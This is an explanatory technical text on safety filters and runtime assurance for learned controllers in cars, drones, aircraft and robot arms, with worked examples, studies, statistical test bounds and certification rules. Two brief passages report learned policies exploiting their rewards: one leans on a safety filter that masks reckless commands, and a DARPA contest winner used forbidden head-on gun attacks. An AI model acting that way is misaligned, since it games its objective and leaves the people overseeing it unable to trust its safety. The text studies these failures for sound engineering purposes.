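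measured distance ≥ v²/8 + 0.2v + 2

At 10 m/s this gives 16.5 m. The formula assumes constant speed during the delay. If the policy is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the filter intervenes, the car reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes act, and the required distance rises to 59 m.

On good roads, the protection makes the car brake earlier than necessary. With dry tyres and an accurate sensor, a car that brakes fully at 56 m stops 19 m before the obstacle.

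### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the unverified policy with a simple backup controller, which in this example applies full braking. Before passing on a command, a monitor predicts the state at the next check. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. With checks every 0.1 s, a car at a steady 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks. At a measured distance of 57 m the car is still safe, but by the next check it would be at 55 m, outside the safe set, so the monitor switches to the brakes immediately.

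If a plant is too complicated for anyone to know a formula for its safe set, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It then accepts the policy's command only if the simulated vehicle reaches a safe resting condition without breaking a limit. For vehicles that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft circling and a spacecraft entering a safe orbit. Running one simulation per check is feasible even with many states, but predictions become less accurate further into the future. If the model has errors, the monitor must predict every state that those errors allow.

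A monitor that returns control as soon as the car is safe again may switch back and forth many times, which wears the brakes and jolts the passengers. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the backup active until a separate condition is met, such as 10 m of extra distance.

If escape manoeuvres are checked in simulation, even the backup controller that proposes them can be unverified. It could be a neural network, for example. If a new manoeuvre fails the check, the vehicle follows the most recent one that passed. The proof then depends on the check and the simulation model.

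### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Full braking at the last moment is abrupt, and a gentler correction would often do. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin h may fall quickly while it is large, but must stop falling when it reaches zero, so the state cannot leave the safe set.

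For the car, leave out the sensor error and delay, and take h = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the obstacle. If a is the acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/4, and the condition becomes

a ≤ −4 + 4αh/v

With α = 0.5, a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when 120 m away. At 90 m it may at most hold its speed, and at 80 m it must brake at 1 m/s². With α = 2, the car can hold its speed until it is 60 m away, but then has to brake harder. The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration cannot change instantly.

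When a plant has several actuators, many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command by solving a quadratic program, which minimises the squared difference between the two subject to one linear inequality for each limit. The only unknowns are the commands, so the program stays small even for a plant with many states. Finding h is difficult because at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the actuators' limits must satisfy the inequality, and it becomes harder as states are added.

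A robust version imposes the inequality for the worst model error. If the brakes deliver between two thirds and all of the commanded deceleration, the filter must command 1.5 m/s² at 80 m to guarantee at least 1 m/s². When the inequality is linear in the errors, it only has to be checked with each error at its minimum or maximum, but five independent errors already give 32 combinations.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, trained a network to serve as both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, and imposed the inequality at every extreme combination of the uncertain parameters. In simulation, the learned controller kept a Segway safe in all runs and took about 4 ms per command. A robust predictive controller took over 200 ms and was safe in at most 21% of runs, though its linear model of a nonlinear plant put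 it at a disadvantage. On a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the learned controller was safe in only 83% of runs. Training enforced the conditions only at sampled states, and a small share of the other states violated them.

### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis looks for the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. Let g(x) be the margin to the limit at state x, negative when the limit is broken. Software computes a function V, the smallest margin that will occur from x onwards if the controller chooses the best commands u and the disturbance w is always the worst:

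V(x) = min( g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) )

It starts from V = g and applies this rule repeatedly until V stops changing. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. A filter that uses this set can pass every command until the state is about to leave the set.

Software usually stores V on a grid, and as in box-by-box Lyapunov checks, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for Robotics*, Bansal (2020) splits a plant into smaller subsystems and combines their results, which made the calculation possible for a ten-state quadrotor model. When the same disturbance affects several subsystems, the combined result can be more cautious than necessary. Faster software also helps. In a three-state benchmark, a simulation of 50 drones took 2.8 hours in MATLAB and under two minutes on two graphics processors.

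A neural network can approximate V for larger plants. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists applications from walking robots to high-speed car racing. But if the network overestimates V, an unsafe state can look safe, so the guarantee is lost unless engineers can bound the network's error.

### Keeping a safe plan

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan at every step instead of relying on a set computed in advance. The plan must start with the policy's command, meet all the limits and end in a safe resting condition. If the filter finds such a plan, it passes the command and stores the rest of the plan. If not, it looks for the command closest to the policy's that has a safe continuation. If that search also fails, the vehicle continues with the stored plan. The filter plans with tighter limits to leave room for disturbances,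 as in tube-based predictive control.

Because the plan can include any manoeuvre, this filter may permit more commands than a filter with a fixed backup. At a measured distance of 45 m, braking is no longer guaranteed to stop the car in time. But with a lateral acceleration of up to 4 m/s², the car can move 3 m sideways in 1.7 s, using 35 m of road. The same allowances for delay and sensor error raise this to 41 m, so the policy's command is still acceptable if the next lane is empty.

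The search takes more computation during operation than the other checks. For a drone with twelve states and four commands, a search over 50 planned steps must find 800 unknowns before the next command is due.

| Filter | Condition at each step | Cost as the number of states grows |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a known safe set | The next state is in the set | The check stays cheap, but finding the set becomes hard |
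| Simplex with simulation | The backup controller reaches a safe resting condition | One simulation per check, more if the model has errors |
| Control barrier function | h falls no faster than αh | The quadratic program stays small, but finding h becomes hard |
| Reachability | V is at least zero at the next state | The grid grows exponentially |
| Predictive filter | A safe plan follows the command | The search grows with the states and the length of the plan |

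### How filters fail

Each of these conditions relies on a model and a state estimate. Suppose ice reduces the car's deceleration to 2 m/s², half the assumed worst case. With the full sensor error and delay, a car that starts braking at a measured 56 m hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

A false state estimate can do as much damage. If a perception network overestimates the distance by 20 m instead of 2 m, the car hits the obstacle at 12 m/s even when the brakes decelerate it at 4 m/s². The filter's record shows no violation before the impact, because the estimated distance was always large enough.

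Limits that can each be met separately may conflict. An obstacle ahead might require braking at 3 m/s² or more while a lorry close behind requires braking at 2 m/s² or less. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. Dawson and colleagues let their program violate the inequalities at a high penalty, which always produces a command but not always a safe one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system with separate filters that deals with the most urgent hazard first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground. A single filter that considers the ground, other aircraft and the airspace together could find a manoeuvre that satisfies all three limits, but it takes much more money and time to develop.

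Even with a single limit, an unexpected gust can push the state just outside the safe set, where there may be no permitted command. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the filter does then, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready.

### Policies that depend on the filter

A filter used during training can hide a policy's mistakes. A policy that always commands full acceleration may earn the same reward as one that brakes in time, because the filter turns both sets of commands into the same motion. The reward then does not discourage the first policy, which will crash if the filter fails.

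Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether policies trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 policies with different filters and learning algorithms, using ten random starting points for each combination, and evaluated them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence.

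Oh and colleagues prove that if a filter passes every command that keeps the state in the largest safe set, then training with it causes no violations, and the best policy trained this way performs as well as the best safe policy. The theorem applies to the policy and filter together, so the policy can still depend completely on the filter. It also assumes that the filter is perfect and stays in place during operation. A more cautious filter could block commands that the best safe policy needs.

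One remedy is to penalize overrides during training. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), the reward falls as the gap between the proposed command and the filter's command grows. Together with other changes to training, this improved final performance and reduced rapid switching between the policy's commands and the filter's. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a touchdown game with the same filter they use in play, so that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. When this filter finds no safe action, it uses a fallback policy that is also learned, so the fallback needs its own evidence of safety.

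### Filters in flight

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in 2014, is a Simplex filter with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies this recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

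In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, called on the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In 1995, researchers studied when an intervention would be unwelcome by asking pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not disturb an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last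 possible moment. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed.

The 2016 recovery shows that a filter can save an aircraft when its main controller has stopped working. The task suited a filter well because the terrain does not move and engineers know the F-16's dynamics in detail.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2024 that learned policies had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 the year before. The team had made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the policies off, but according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights. Rewarding a policy for winning is not enough to make it respect limits such as a minimum separation. In a simulated DARPA contest in 2020, the winning policy relied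 on head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

The X-62A flights show that learned policies can control a fighter under close supervision. They are weaker evidence for automatic filters, because a human pilot was the final safeguard. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed the pilot to intervene, the true share of flights needing intervention could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

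### Filters on robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to one such model, π0.5. In its test, SafeLIBERO, a simulated robot arm must complete a task, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, without disturbing a nearby object. AEGIS draws one ellipsoid around the gripper and another around the nearby object, and keeps them apart. *VLSA* reports that the barrier function h stayed positive as the arm approached an obstacle.

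Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO and found the robot still disturbed the object in 31% of runs, compared with 83% without a filter. A positive h means only that the gripper is clear of the object's estimated position, so the forearm can still hit the object, and so can the gripper if the estimate is wrong. Agarwal therefore placed five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and used the camera to track the object if it moved. The next table gives averages over six simulated conditions, five with a moving object. OSCBF is a filter that corrects the torques at the robot's joints.

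| Filter | Disturbed the object | Completed the task | Completed it without disturbing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 29% |
| AEGIS | 36% | 63% | 45% |
| OSCBF | 49% | 65% | 42% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27% | 61% | 50% |

The filters are hard to rank from these figures because each encloses the robot in a different volume. When Agarwal enclosed the object in a sphere for OSCBF, OSCBF's disturbance rate in one condition fell from 32% to 26%, close to the 22% for Agarwal's filter. The criterion is also strict, since any movement of the object by more than 1 mm counts as a disturbance. If only recorded contact between robot and object counts, the rate is 54% without a filter and 13% with Agarwal's.

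The filter hardly changed overall task success, but it changed how the robot failed. In tests with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but did not complete its task rose from 1.5% to 22%. The filter can block a movement but cannot make the policy find another route, and the policy does not take the corrections into account until it next plans a group of movements.

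Perception caused some of the remaining collisions. In six of 624 runs, the filter protected the wrong object because a language model had named it. But the robot still disturbed a stationary object in 14% of runs when the object's exact position and shape were known. The filter predicts the forearm's motion only approximately and doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm. When its quadratic program has no solution, the filter passes on the policy's original command, although this is when a backup is most needed. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

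A real SO-101 arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. The filter took about 2 ms per command on a laptop processor, compared with 177 ms for each call to the policy, so computing time was not an obstacle.

The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the robot's whole body and anything it is holding. On SafeLIBERO, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 23% to 91%, and the robot completed more tasks. These results are not directly comparable with Agarwal's, because the unfiltered policy collided in 77% of runs in this study and 83% in Agarwal's. The researchers also ran the filter on a real Franka arm among moving obstacles and people who interfered with it.

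Some filters are learned from images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that these filters reduced collisions but were less reliable than versions that received the true positions of obstacles. The image-based filters still had high collision rates on two tasks, grabbing and wiping.

### A learned planner above a robust controller

In a layered design, a learned planner chooses the path, and a robust controller with a proven error bound follows it. The planner can remain unverified if every path it proposes respects that bound.

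Suppose the 1 kg drone from the earlier examples flies along a line with a drag of 0.5 N for each metre per second. The planner supplies a position, a speed and the push they require. The tracking controller adds a correction of −4 times the position error and −3.5 times the speed error. If e is the position error and w the force of the wind, then

d²e/dt² = −4e − 4 de/dt + w

If the drone starts on the path, a wind force of up to 1 N cannot push it more than 0.25 m off the path. A drone 0.5 m wide therefore needs a gap of at least 1 m, plus an allowance for error in its estimated position.

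The correction can need up to 1.15 N of the roughly 7 N that the tilt limit allows, so the plan may use at most 5.8 N. This rules out the sudden switch from 4 m/s to −4 m/s that a planner commanded in an earlier example, because the reversal now has to take at least 1.4 s.

A small program can check the gap and the push along every proposed path. If a path fails, the drone stays on the last accepted path, which must end in a hover. Each new path must also begin at the position and speed that the old path sets for that moment. Otherwise, the initial error is not zero and the 0.25 m bound no longer applies.

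Bansal's thesis takes a similar approach to ground robots, using learned perception to interpret the surroundings and a model of the robot's dynamics to plan and control its motion. The robots navigated unfamiliar buildings and moved around people using only onboard cameras and other visual sensors. The thesis also uses reachability analysis to detect when the learned component is failing and to correct the robot's motion.

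Larger systems can have a filter at each level. Hobbs and colleagues describe an uncrewed aircraft in which separate filters protect its stability, the commands for following waypoints, the waypoints themselves and the assignment of tasks. A manoeuvre can be safe in the short term but still make the mission impossible, for instance by using too much fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a high-level command still lets the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its budget. Without such a check, a drone's planner could switch endlessly between passing a tree on the left and on the right, so that the drone avoids the tree but never reaches its destination.

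## Judging whether the evidence is enough to operate

Before a drone with a learned planner flies near people, an assessor working for the developer, the operator or a regulator has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. The evidence is usually a mix of proofs, test results and flight records, which support different parts of the safety claim.

### Three parts of a safety claim

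Take the claim that the drone from the layered design never strays more than 0.25 m from its planned path. Suppose that its controller also uses a neural network to predict and cancel some drag that the linear model leaves out. The claim then needs three kinds of support:

1. A proof about the model: if the unknown force never exceeds 1 N, the drone stays within 0.25 m of the path.
2. Evidence for the error bound: the network's error stays within 0.25 N at speeds up to 4 m/s, and gusts in permitted weather push with at most 0.75 N.
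3. Evidence about operation: the drone stays below 4 m/s and flies only in permitted weather.

A simulation of the model in which the force stays within 1 N but the drone strays 0.3 m would refute the proof, and engineers would have to correct it. One accurate measurement of 1.2 N, at a permitted speed and in permitted weather, would refute the error bound, and they would have to enlarge the uncertainty set. A flight log that shows 4.5 m/s, or a take-off in a storm, would refute the claim about operation, and they would have to restrict or redesign the operation.

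The parts also depend on one another. An unknown force of up to 1 N can change the drone's speed by up to 0.37 m/s, so the planner may plan speeds of at most 3.6 m/s. At a planned speed of 3.8 m/s, a gust could take the drone to 4.17 m/s, where the network's error bound no longer applies and the proof, though still correct, no longer describes the drone.

The accidents described earlier involved gaps that no proof covered. The Qantas accident showed that the assumed set of sensor errors was too small, and the 737 MAX crashes disproved the operational claim that pilots would respond immediately to MCAS.

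### What failure-free tests can show

If a system fails in a fraction ε of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. So 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1%.

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general formula. With k failures in n runs, the bound is the ε that solves

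Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to 0.16%. A developer who repairs the fault and then counts the other 2,999 runs as failure-free is combining tests of two different systems. The same applies after retraining a network.

Designers commonly work to a target of about one per billion flight hours for an airliner's worst failures. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete. The flaw behind the Qantas accident pitched an aircraft down on only one known flight in about 28 million hours, yet by the formula this record supports an upper bound no lower than one per 6 million hours. Engineers who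 claim much lower rates have to combine evidence about individual parts with an argument about how those parts fail together, and shared causes such as ice or common software can invalidate that argument.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble operation. Suppose a developer makes 100 flights on each of 30 days, and whether the drone fails depends on the day's weather. The 3,000 flights are then closer to 30 independent tests, which support an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate. If the drone never fails in calm air but fails on one flight in 50 in strong gusts, 3,000 flights in calm air will produce no failures. If 10% of operational flights encounter strong gusts, the true failure rate is 0.2%, twice the 0.1% upper bound that the formula gives. Simulation makes millions of runs practical, but the resulting bound applies to the failure rate in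 the simulator.

Tests are more informative when they measure the margin as well as whether the system passed. The 1 N limit on the unknown force is more credible if the largest force in 3,000 flights was 0.6 N than if it was 0.98 N, although the drone passed every test in both cases. Hardware tests also include the wiring, timing and software that a proof about equations leaves out.

### Guarantees from sampled conditions

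The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, uses random samples to design a controller and bound its risk. The engineer draws N plants or disturbances from the distribution expected in operation, then finds the design that performs best while meeting the requirements for every sample. The risk is the probability that this design would violate the requirements on a new draw.

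For a convex design problem with d adjustable numbers, a later and tighter version of the theory gives the same bound as a test with d − 1 failures. Suppose the only adjustable number is the force limit for the drone's proof. The engineer records the largest force on each of 3,000 independent flights and sets the limit to the highest value. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of future flights will exceed it. With five adjustable numbers, the bound would be about 0.3%.

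These statements contain two probabilities. The 0.1% bounds the risk on future flights, while the remaining 5% is the chance that the recorded flights were unrepresentative by bad luck. Reducing that chance from 5% to one in a million raises the bound on the risk only from 0.1% to 0.46%.

A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities, unlike one based on sampling. The original satellite controller is unstable for about one random satellite in 40,000. If an engineer sampled 10,000 satellites and found none unstable, they could correctly bound the risk at 0.03%, but worst-case analysis would correctly reject the same controller. The sampled guarantee does not identify which satellites are unstable, and an affected satellite would be unstable every day.

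The convexity requirement excludes most neural networks. Pick-to-Learn removes it by placing any design method inside a loop:

1. Check the current controller on all the recorded samples that are not in the training set, which is empty at first.
2. If it violates the requirement on any of them, move the worst one into the training set and redesign the controller using that set.
3. Repeat until the controller meets the requirement on every sample outside the training set.

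The leftover samples act somewhat like a test set, because the controller meets the requirement on them without having been trained on them. But the method used them to decide what to train on, so the ordinary test formula would be too optimistic. Paccagnan and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this and depends on the size of the final training set. If 10 of 3,000 samples end up in that set, the risk is at most about 0.7%, with 95% confidence.

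A conventional test could give a tighter bound in this example. If the engineer trained on 2,000 samples and the controller then passed tests on the other 1,000, the bound would be 0.3%. Pick-to-Learn is more useful when data are scarce and setting some aside for testing would make the controller worse.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone with six state variables that had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden regions. They compared it with a method that divides the state space into regions and uses recorded noise to bound the probability of moving between them, which AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022) explains. With 50 recorded gust sequences, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed an average success rate above 64%, compared with 38% for the other method. Pick-to-Learn clearly made better use of the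 data, but a 64% guarantee would not justify flying near people.

The bounds can also be loose. In a one-state example with 128 samples, the average bound on the risk was 29%, while the true risk was 16%. PAC-Bayes, an established statistical method that bounds the risk of a distribution of controllers, gave a bound of 35%.

In another experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues drew 10,000 random versions of each of two standard plants, one of them a helicopter. As they widened the range of the parameters, a classical design with one Lyapunov function for all versions eventually failed. Pick-to-Learn still found good controllers because it allows a separate Lyapunov function for each version. When the classical design succeeds, though, its common Lyapunov function also covers plants between the sampled ones, even if the plant changes during operation.

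An assessor should ask how many designs the developer tried before presenting this one. Paccagnan and colleagues note that a developer who tries ten different design methods must multiply δ by ten. The samples must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, so gusts recorded in summer do not support a guarantee for winter.

### Searching for failures

Falsification applies the kind of search used in counterexample training to a finished system. A program runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to breaking a limit, and adjusts the wind, starting state or timing of faults to bring the next run closer. Any failure it finds disproves the claim that the simulated system stays within its limits, and engineers can then try to reproduce the failure on the real system.

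A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. The search picks test cases meant to cause failures instead of drawing them at random from operation, so the 3/n rule does not apply. It may also keep refining one near miss and never reach a different kind of failure.

The flaw in the Qantas aircraft would have been hard to find in this way. The flight computers used a false angle only if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. If each spike lasts 0.1 seconds and the program varies the time between their starts from 0 to 60 seconds, only about one choice in 600 causes the failure. For all other choices the computers use nearly the correct angle, so the simulation results don't indicate which way to adjust the timing.

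Engineers can test a program that searches a simulation for failures by planting a known fault and checking whether the program finds it. They can also make the program try every mode of the system's software and every change between modes. Formal verification covers all the cases in a model, but so far only for fairly small systems.

### How current rules treat learned components

Aircraft requirements already set stability margins for feedback loops, usually the military values of 6 dB in gain and 45 degrees in phase. Authorities sometimes relax them for a particular aircraft, as they did for the X-29. Engineers can check a smooth neural network controller against these margins by linearising it at each flight condition or by measuring its response in flight. A network that meets the margins may still respond badly to a large deviation.

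Software certification is harder to apply to learned components. Developers have to trace each function to a written requirement and test that requirement (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*). A trained network's individual weights can't be traced to requirements in this way. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) found fundamental incompatibilities between traditional assurance methods and some aspects of machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems.

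The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), classifies AI systems by level. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned controller on an unsupervised drone would therefore be Level 3. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

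Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. EASA can assess a particular product before the rules are final. According to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*, it already applies its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

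In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is a plan and not a regulation, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Airways Magazine, the roadmap separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation, and favours introducing AI in small steps. A drone controller such as Neural-Fly would need evidence for both kinds of system, because its network stays fixed while its coefficients adapt. A US government research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

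The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one such standard together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give a planned publication date of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) explains that the first issue covers supervised learning completed before operation. EUROCAE plans to analyse separately what is missing for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, so developers of controllers trained that way will have to wait longer for a common standard.

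In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles from the first safety requirements through data, design and testing to monitoring after release. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera network works as designed but fails to recognise an unusual obstacle.

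Much of this guidance concerns the development process. Following that process does not establish an error bound, but it does help an assessor find the relevant evidence. For example, EASA's framework requires developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes this domain as a key part of the developer's argument and a guide for choosing the training data. For the drone, it would include the 4 m/s speed limit and the permitted weather.

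EASA also requires more evidence for a software tool when people rely more on its output. An AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what it produces. By this reasoning, engineers could use an untrusted program to propose a Lyapunov function if a separate check proved the function valid.

### Monitoring the assumptions in service

Evidence about operation has to be gathered for as long as the system is in use. EASA advises authorities to ask how the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

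The most direct signal for the drone is the unknown force, which the flight computer can calculate by comparing the measured acceleration with the acceleration that the push, the known drag and the network's prediction should produce. If the force exceeds 1 N by more than the measurement error, the uncertainty set no longer holds, even if the drone is still close to its path.

This signal comes earlier than the tracking error. If the force jumps from zero to a steady 2 N, the drone takes 0.84 seconds to stray 0.25 m. If a steady wind of 0.8 N has already pushed it 0.2 m off the path, it takes only 0.37 seconds. The monitor has to detect the change and start a response within that time. If the drone strays more than 0.25 m while the calculated force stays below 1 N, something other than the force is at fault, perhaps a sensor, an unmodelled delay or the proof.

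| Measured signal | What has probably changed | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown force above 1 N | Wind, payload, damage or the network's error | Use a wider tube, or switch to the backup |
| Speed above 4 m/s | The network is outside its training range | Slow down |
| Motors respond later than the model allows | The actuator or its electronics | Use a slower controller that tolerates the delay |
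| Growing oscillation | The stability margin is nearly gone | Switch to a controller with a larger margin |
| Independent sensors disagree | The state estimate | Stop using the faulty sensor, or land if it is unknown |
| The safety filter intervenes more often than in tests | The policy or its surroundings | Limit the mission and investigate |

The response should depend on which guarantees remain valid. If engineers have also proved the tracking bound for a force of 1.5 N, the drone can continue with a tube of 0.375 m. It then needs gaps of 1.25 m instead of 1 m, so it may have to take a more open route. If the force exceeds every limit they prepared for, a backup controller should make the drone hover or land. This backup must not rely on the assumption that has failed. For example, a landing controller that uses the same camera is of little help when the camera's readings are wrong.

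Some assumptions can fail without producing a warning signal. An unmapped cable may not affect any measurement until the drone hits it, so the evidence for the map has to come from a source other than those measurements.

Slow changes may show up only in the records of many flights. Suppose the unknown force exceeded 0.8 N on 1% of test flights, then on 10 of the next 200 flights. At the earlier rate, engineers would expect two such flights in 200, and the probability of at least 10 would be below one in 20,000. No flight has exceeded the 1 N limit, but something has changed, and engineers should look for a cause such as worn propellers, a new season or a software update.

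If the force later reaches 1.3 N, raising the alarm threshold to that value would stop the alarms, but the proof would still cover only forces up to 1 N. The engineers would have to repeat the proof for the larger force and accept a tube of at least 0.325 m, or restrict the drone to weaker winds.
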